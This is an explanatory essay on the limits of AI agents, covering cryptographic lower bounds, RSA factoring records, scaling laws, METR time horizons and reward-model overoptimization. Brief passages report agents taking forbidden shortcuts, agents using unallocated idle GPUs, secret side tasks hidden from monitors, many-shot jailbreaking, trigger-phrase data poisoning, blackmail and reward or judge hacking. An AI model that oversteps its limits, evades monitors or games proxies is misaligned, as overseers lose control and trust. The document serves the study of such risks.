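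Stiefel and Coggan (2020), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that energy use will prevent superintelligence. They base this on the energy consumption of present-day semiconductor chips, so the limit is technological and better chips could relax it. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, derives lower bounds on the energy that an intelligent system needs from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. These bounds would constrain an agent in practice only if its task required an enormous number of erasures.

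Guessing a secret key can be such a task. Suppose an agent has to try all 2²⁵⁶ possible values of a 256-bit key and erases one bit per attempt. At Landauer's limit, it would need about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, which is the Sun's entire output for 3 × 10²² years. Greater intelligence would not reduce this energy if the agent had to search this way, but the agent could avoid the search by finding a copy of the key or a weakness in the code.

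### Proven minimums and best known methods

Showing that no shortcut exists requires proving a lower bound, a minimum number of steps that every possible method needs. For example, ten cards can be in 3,628,800 orders, and comparing two cards gives at most 1 bit of information, so any method that sorts them only by comparing pairs will sometimes need at least 22 comparisons.

For most hard problems, the proven minimum amount of computation is far below what the best known method uses. One example is the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is the sum of all the products formed by taking exactly one number from each row and each column. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of the same table, ad − bc, differs only in signs, and determinants are quick to compute even for large tables. But Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026)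 explains that the work of computing a permanent keeps doubling as the table grows, even with the best known method that only adds and multiplies.

With 30 rows, that method takes over ten billion steps. For more than 40 years, however, the best proven minimum for m rows grew only as m² log m, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). That is a few thousand steps for 30 rows. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and an OpenAI system separately proved that if a method uses only addition and multiplication, the number of steps it needs eventually outgrows every fixed power of m. Mathematicians call this result VP ≠ VNP.

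This bound still leaves an agent several ways around it. Naru News points out that an ordinary computer can manipulate 0s and 1s in any way, which leaves more room for shortcuts. An agent may also need only an approximate answer, and a randomised program can estimate the permanent quickly if none of the numbers is negative. The more general question, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, and it remains open.

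RSA, a system that protects much of the internet's traffic, has no such proof behind it. An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes. N determines both primes, so an attacker has all the necessary information, and the only obstacle is the work of finding them. Nobody has proved that this work is hard, and the proven minimum is little more than the time it takes to read N. Such a proof would also settle P versus NP, because anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them.

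When people say that RSA is secure, they are relying on the cost of the best known method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve. This cost grows roughly as:

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

In 2020, researchers used the sieve to factor an 829-bit number. The job took about 2,700 core-years, meaning years of work by a single processor core (*RSA-250 Factored*, 2020). The record stood until September 2026, when Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number. Graphics chips (GPUs) and AI agents helped, according to kjfriedo in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Sixteen days later, the Anthropic researcher Weis announced in *RSA-896* (2026) that he had factored an 896-bit number with Claude.

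Claude's contribution was to adapt existing software to run on GPUs. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) describes the new records as "faster engineering, not a math break". By the formula above, an 896-bit key is about seven times as hard to factor as an 829-bit key. A 1,024-bit key would be about 30 times harder than the 896-bit key and take about 900 GPU-years. The roughly 1,100 GPUs that Weis's run used on average would need ten months to factor it. A 2,048-bit key would be 35 billion times harder than the current record.

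Those multiples hold only while the number field sieve remains the best method. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents at Google DeepMind found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys in November, although 2,048-bit keys remained secure. In December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Those weaknesses had always been there, so a forecast that an agent can't break a particular code is partly a forecast about which methods it might discover.

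### How many agents, and for how long

The limits set by chips and electricity are the least permanent but the easiest to measure. If each agent kept one 700-watt chip busy, 10,000 agents would draw 7 megawatts, which an overseer could read from a power meter. Power use gives only a rough count of agents, because one chip can serve several small agents, while a large model may need many chips.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows what agents can do with such a budget. Its agents settled a famous open problem by proving that a smoothly moving fluid can reach unlimited speed in a finite time under these equations. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once in the successful group and that they had the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. That is at most 880,000 agent-hours,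 or about 100 years of continuous work by one agent. The actual total is probably lower, since OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during the run.

The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) while solving the problem, or at least 148,000 per agent-hour. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes the company's estimate of the cost as "millions of dollars". If the full 880,000 agent-hours is right, each million dollars is a little over a dollar per agent-hour.

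It is hard to know in advance how much effort, measured in agent-hours, a problem needs. In the same project, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in around 50 hours. The total was roughly 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the ceiling for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI had included this problem among the "easier" ones but was still surprised when the agents solved it.

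Adding agents also helps less when some steps have to wait for others. If a share s of the work must happen in sequence and N agents can divide the rest perfectly, they finish faster than one agent by a factor of:

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With 10,000 agents and s = 1%, the factor is 99. Doubling the number of agents raises it only to 99.5. A limit on the number of agents may therefore matter less than a limit on how long they run.

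Better algorithms loosen both limits. If a new method halves the computing that a task requires, the same chips can do twice as much of that work. Three such improvements would let 110,000 agent-hours do what once took 880,000. OpenAI upgraded its agents to a further-trained model partway through the Navier–Stokes run, so the work done per agent-hour varied even within those 88 hours. A hardware cap holds down what agents can do only if whoever sets it keeps lowering it as methods improve.

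The cap can also leave out hardware that nobody has assigned to the task. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that Weis's record used idle GPUs. An agent that could find and use such machines would exceed any limit based on its official allocation.

### A formula for limited effort

The limits so far restrict what an agent can achieve. A common model of bounded rationality goes further and predicts how often an agent with limited resources will choose each action. It starts from a default policy p₀, which gives the probability of each action if the agent puts no effort into the choice. The agent can change these probabilities to gain utility, but changing them has a cost. It picks the new probabilities p that maximise:

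Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) × KL(p‖p₀)

The first term is expected utility. The second contains the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(p‖p₀) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/p₀(a))

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The larger β is, the smaller the penalty for the agent to depart from its default.

The best choice turns out to be:

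p*(a) = p₀(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z

Z is the sum of p₀(a) exp(βU(a)) over all actions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why p* is best, take logarithms and rearrange to get U(a) = (1/β) × (ln(p*(a)/p₀(a)) + ln Z). Putting this into the quantity that the agent maximises turns it into:

(1/β) × (ln Z − KL(p‖p*))

Z doesn't depend on p, so the agent can only minimize the divergence from p*, which it does by setting p = p*. The probability of each action is therefore proportional to p₀·exp(βU).

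Suppose an agent starts with two equally likely actions, worth 1 and 0, and β is 2. The formula gives the better action a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%.

| Policy | Chance of the better action | Expected utility | Cost of departing from the default | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the default | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Follow the formula | 88% | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Always take the better action | 100% | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

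Choosing perfectly would take more resources here than it is worth. At β = 5, the agent would take the better action 99% of the time, and at β = 0 it would keep its default. The same formula gives the probability that a gas molecule has a particular energy, with 1/kT in place of β and minus the energy in place of utility. The formula follows from well-tested physics for the gas, but for an agent it follows from an assumption about the resources needed to change its behaviour.

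An observer can measure β from outside only with some help. For two actions a and b, the formula implies:

ln(p(a)/p(b)) = ln(p₀(a)/p₀(b)) + β(U(a) − U(b))

An observer can infer only the product of β and the difference in utility from an agent's choices. An agent that picks the better action 88% of the time might have β = 2 and a utility difference of 1, or β = 0.2 and a difference of 10. It might have little computing power, or it might have plenty but care little about the result.

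In the office experiments with forbidden shortcuts, blocking the official route raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. If the default stayed the same, the product of β and the shortcut's added utility was about 2.4. This figure pools ten models, and the counts don't determine β and the utility separately.

An evaluator can do better with a task that has a known score. The evaluator first measures p₀ by making both actions worth the same and recording how often the agent picks each, then makes one action worth a point more and calculates β per point from the change. If the agent started at 50% and moved to 88%, β is 2, and the formula predicts 98% for a two-point advantage. This prediction assumes that the agent values the second point as much as the first and that β doesn't change with the stakes. If the agent stays near 88%, at least one of those assumptions is wrong,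 or the formula doesn't describe how the agent chooses.

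## Scaling laws: predicting performance from compute and data

Before training the model inside an agent, developers want to predict how good a model they will get from a given amount of computing power. A leading model is too expensive to train twice, so they train many small ones and extrapolate, using fitted formulas called scaling laws. The inputs are the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), the amount of training text, and the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations). All three are easy to measure without looking inside the model.

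### Loss and the first power laws

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss on the token that does come next is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to that token. The loss is 0 if p was 100%, 0.69 if p was 50%, and 2.30 if p was 10%. Researchers average the loss over a large sample of text that the model wasn't trained on.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When there was plenty of data, the loss depended on the number of parameters N as follows:

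L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This is a power law, meaning that multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the result by a fixed factor. Here, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050. With the number of parameters fixed, the shape of the network hardly mattered, and changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. This is successful coarse-graining, because the number of parameters predicts the loss almost as well as a long description of the network would.

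The laws also implied that developers with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that size and data should instead grow in equal proportions, each by a factor of about 3.2 for the same increase in compute.

Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the network. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and read off losses partway through, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. Nobody had noticed that their law applied only to models trained this way.

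Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, should have been a quarter of the size and trained on four times as much text. To test this, they trained such a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, over seven points higher than Gopher.

### A prediction for ten times the compute

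Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because people's next words are never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph, refitted the formula and got different constants.

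| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

The original fit was wrong because the fitting program stopped too early, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The early stop also produced an error range so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs, when the team had fewer than 500. Rounding the constants for publication made the fit worse. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the original constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirms the wider error range and finds that the advice to scale model size and data equally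 still holds.

That advice follows from the formula. Training takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed budget, a 1% larger model must train on about 1% less text. This lowers the second term by α% and raises the third by β%. The best split is where the two changes cancel, so that α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the full derivation and notes that α and β are nearly equal in practice, which keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant as budgets grow.

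Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With ten times the compute, both numbers rise by √10, to about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula then gives:

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Cost of limited size | 0.081 | 0.055 |
| Cost of limited data | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Predicted loss | 1.974 | 1.921 |

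The loss falls by less than 3%, although the part that training can reduce falls by a third. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives the right token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. Kaplan and colleagues' compute law includes no irreducible loss, and predicts an 11% fall for the same tenfold increase.

With the original constants, the formula gives 1.921 for Chinchilla, so the mistake in the constants changes the forecast about as much as a tenfold increase in compute does. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula fits Hoffmann and colleagues' full set of results well, but that when it is fitted only to small runs, its predictions for larger runs get worse as the gap in compute widens.

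### Where the power laws might come from

Physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of molecules, but scaling laws have several partial explanations and no accepted complete one.

In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that a model learns many separate skills, starting with the most frequently useful ones. Suppose predicting text requires the nth most common skill with a frequency proportional to 1/n^(1+α). A model that has learned the first n skills still makes mistakes on all the rest, and their combined frequency is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If the number of skills learned is proportional to model size, avoidable loss follows a power law in model size with exponent α. At an exponent of 0.35, each doubling of model size removes about a fifth of the avoidable loss. The model may learn each skill quite suddenly, but there are so many skills that the total loss falls smoothly.

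Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan suggested a geometric explanation in 2020. They treat the data as points in a space with d dimensions, which the model divides into N small cells, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the model draws a straight line across each cell, its error grows with the square of the width, and the loss with the square of the error, so the loss is proportional to N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.35 would then mean about 11 dimensions, and Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 about 53. Almost any exponent fits some number of dimensions, so the theory can predict the exponent only if d is measured separately.

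*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes it as unclear why cross-entropy loss falls as a power law, and adds that explanations for squared error are hard to extend to it. Without an explanation, nobody can derive where the law should stop working.

### From loss to ability

Predicting whether a model can add numbers, write software or find a security flaw is much harder than predicting its loss, but most people care about these abilities rather than the loss itself.

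In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of abilities that were absent in small models and present in large ones. They called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted them. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump usually comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and is marked correct only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the score is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power.

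| Accuracy per token | Score for whole answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady progress in the left column looks like a long period of failure followed by a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit on sums, its scores improved smoothly with model size. They also found that over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

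This is a strong reply to the claim that models change abruptly inside, and it means forecasters can track partial credit in small models and use it to calculate performance on whole answers. It's less comforting for someone who needs the whole answer, since a password with nine correct characters out of ten doesn't work. Changing the score also doesn't remove every jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on certain tasks, models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even when the researchers used continuous measures. The threshold was about the same for models of different sizes. If that holds up, loss is a good summary of a model's ability, but someone still has to find the threshold for each task.

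A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a better score on a multiple-choice test. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong answer 10%, so it answers correctly. A better model might give them 30% and 40%. Its loss on the right answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong. A law for the loss on correct text doesn't predict how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong answers.

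On some tasks, larger models even do worse than smaller ones. In a 2023 paper, Ian McKenzie and colleagues described 11 such tasks, which they had found through a public contest. In one, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. Larger models were more likely to answer 3, presumably because they had learned the usual value more firmly. However, when Wei and another group of colleagues tried the 11 tasks on models trained with five times as much compute, performance still fell steadily on only four. On six, it fell and then recovered. A forecaster who extrapolated the decline would have been wrong about most of the tasks, and so would one who assumed from the loss that performance would not decline.

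Researchers can also skip the loss and look for patterns in the scores of many existing models. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues did this in 2024 with about 100 public models. A few numbers summarised most of the variation across standard benchmarks, and within each family of models, these numbers rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into ability. An S-shaped curve related the summary numbers to performance on harder tasks, including some that had seemed emergent, and results from weaker models were enough to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. The method requires no new training, but it assumes that new models will resemble the old ones. This assumption can fail if a developer trains a model heavily for the benchmarks, which can raise its summary numbers without improving its performance on the harder tasks.

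### S-shaped curves for reinforcement learning

The loss formulas describe learning to predict text. Much of the recent progress in agents comes from reinforcement learning, where developers measure the share of problems a model solves. That share can't exceed 100%, so a curve that flattens at the top is a more natural choice than a power law. In 2025, Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training methods and fitted this formula:

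R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Two hypothetical training methods show why the ceiling matters. Both start at 20% and have B = 1. The fast method has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point after 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow method has a ceiling of 70% and reaches its halfway point after 4,000.

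| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 56% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 68% |

A developer who compared them at 1,000 hours would pick the wrong one. Khatri and colleagues found that some design choices raised the ceiling, while many others, such as the order of the training problems, mostly affected how fast the model approached it. They used the early part of one run to predict its later performance, and the prediction remained accurate up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

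This is good evidence for a single method on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The ceiling depends on the method, so a forecaster can't use the curve to predict what a better method will achieve. When the reward comes from an imperfect proxy instead of a checkable answer, more optimisation can eventually make the real result worse.

### Measuring tasks in human time

Benchmarks saturate, and a score of 80% on one test is hard to compare with 80% on another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

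METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each task to the AI agent six times and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b is the steepness. With a horizon of two hours and b = 1, an agent would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

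The horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent can run, since agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do. Success also varies between tasks of the same length, so an agent doesn't have an even chance on every task at its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

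In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks. The overall doubling time stayed the same, but it was much shorter for recent models. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, and the last column of the table shows what that horizon would be after one year of growth at each rate.

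| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Forecast after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | About 90 hours |

All three rates come from one dataset, and the forecasts differ by a factor of almost five because of where the trend line starts. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

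The interval is so wide because METR had few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly harder. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So the time horizon can double at a steady rate without steady progress in whatever makes tasks hard.

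*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in the human times to the analysis. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that stretches every human time by the same factor moves the whole trend line up without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time. The slope would change if METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

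The most important limit on these results is that METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that can be checked automatically. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the conversion to horizons, because Naam's extrapolations start from a general capability index instead of direct measurements. But METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

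METR's latest results are consistent with this. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new evaluations for AI research, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models lag on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

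### When the pace itself changes

A trend over calendar time combines the growth of training budgets with the rate at which people find better methods, and either can change, so it is not a law about compute. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined such a change using Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

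The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a speed-up on this index by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The factor drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check the index but not much of the reasoning about causes.

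In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates what it would take to double the rate of capability growth, which depends on both training compute and better methods. If compute grows at its usual rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the researchers' work speeds up, it must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. The assumptions are rough, but the calculation shows why forecasters can't simply extend the past trend now that AI contributes to the research behind it.

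Scores on a single benchmark can rise even faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

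The March scores were almost no help in predicting this, because it is hard to tell from a score near the bottom of an S-shaped curve when the steep part will come. Astra's two results differ by almost 30 points even though both used the same model. The software around a model also affects performance, and scaling laws usually leave it out.

### Scaling laws for safety

Some researchers have tried to fit similar curves to quantities that matter for safety, such as how well a weaker AI system can oversee a stronger one. In 2025, Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues had language models play oversight games against each other and related the results to the models' general ability, using Elo ratings like those in chess. Their forecasts for the same gap in ability varied widely with the form of oversight. They estimated that an overseer 400 points weaker than the system it was checking would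 succeed 52% of the time in debates, but between 9% and 14% of the time in the three other games, which included spotting a hidden flaw in computer code.

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a related plan to find scaling laws for automated monitors, AI systems that watch other agents for misbehaviour. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) reports how detection depends on the relative strength of the agent and the monitor. The agents in that test were told to pursue a second task in secret, so the results describe how easily a monitor catches such behaviour, not how often agents would choose it.

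Attacks on models can also follow simple rules. Cem Anil and colleagues reported in 2024 that filling a prompt with examples of an assistant giving harmful answers makes a model more likely to give one itself, and that the effect follows a power law in the number of examples, up to hundreds. In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on text that included poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish whenever they saw a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the attack did not require a fixed share of the training data.

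These laws forecast whether a monitor will notice something or an attack will work. Like the laws for loss and time horizons, they take the system's goal as given, because researchers set the task and measure how well the system does it. The formulas omit factors that determine what a system will try to do when nobody has set the task. For example, Anthropic's training on principles and stories made Claude much less likely to blackmail, but a law whose only inputs are model size, data and compute has no term for the content of the training text. Similarly, a model with a 16-hour time horizon has the same horizon whether it uses that ability to finish its assigned work or to get around its restrictions.

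## How far a system can be optimised against an imperfect measure

Developers can score some tasks directly, but they often have to rely on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. For example, people can't read every answer a model produces in training, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the first model to earn high scores from the reward model.

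*Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 warning that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version quantifies how hard a model can optimise a particular proxy before the real results stop improving, which a developer needs to know.

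### Choosing on a noisy score

Suppose each candidate answer has a true value X, and the proxy gives it the score X + Z, where Z is an error. Assume that X and Z are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and the same variance. Half the variance of the score is then noise. If a candidate scores 4, its expected true value is:

E[X | score = 4] = 4 × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) = 2

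This follows from symmetry. X and Z have the same distribution and add up to 4, so their expected contributions are equal.

Noise of this kind makes the result disappointing but not harmful, since a candidate that scores 8 still has an expected true value of 4. If raising the score lowers the true value, something other than this noise must be the cause, and *Embedded Agency* lists three other mechanisms. Optimisation may go beyond the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated, it may raise the proxy without affecting what causes the goal, or an agent may manipulate the proxy on purpose. For example, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher because informative answers tend to be long, so that padding an answer raises its score without improving its quality.

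Errors that are correlated with the true value can also do harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that for normal distributions and high scores s, the expected true value is about:

s × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. The paper considers the case where true values vary more than the errors, which keeps the result positive. If the errors vary more, the result can be negative. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, a candidate that scores 4 has an expected true value of −1.

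### The first fitted curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true value changes as optimisation continues. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

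They optimised against the proxy in two ways, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. For both methods, they measured the distance d from the original policy as the square root of the KL divergence. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 for 1,000 answers and only 3.2 for 60,000.

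The gold score, relative to where it started, followed these formulas:

Best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Broadly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's faults lower it. The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

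With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers lowers the gain to 1.16, even though the chosen answer has a higher proxy score.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000. They made this prediction in advance, though it extended the range of d by only about a third. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

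β fell smoothly as reward models grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of their size. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the model being optimised mattered less than one might expect. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same distance.

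Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, so an amount that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

### Other shapes and other inputs

The same rise and fall has appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so it is unclear from the data which formula is right. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model was trained on rubric scores to answer medical questions. Its gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%.

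Optimising against an imperfect measure sometimes brings no real improvement at all. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics, using other language models to judge the answers without an answer key. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points. In one pairing, the share of these answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model improved by about five points.

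An imperfect proxy can also be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that adds the same constant to every true value. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks the answers perfectly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as best-of-n selection gets stronger. The true reward may therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover. Someone who knows only that the proxy is imperfect can't tell which will happen.

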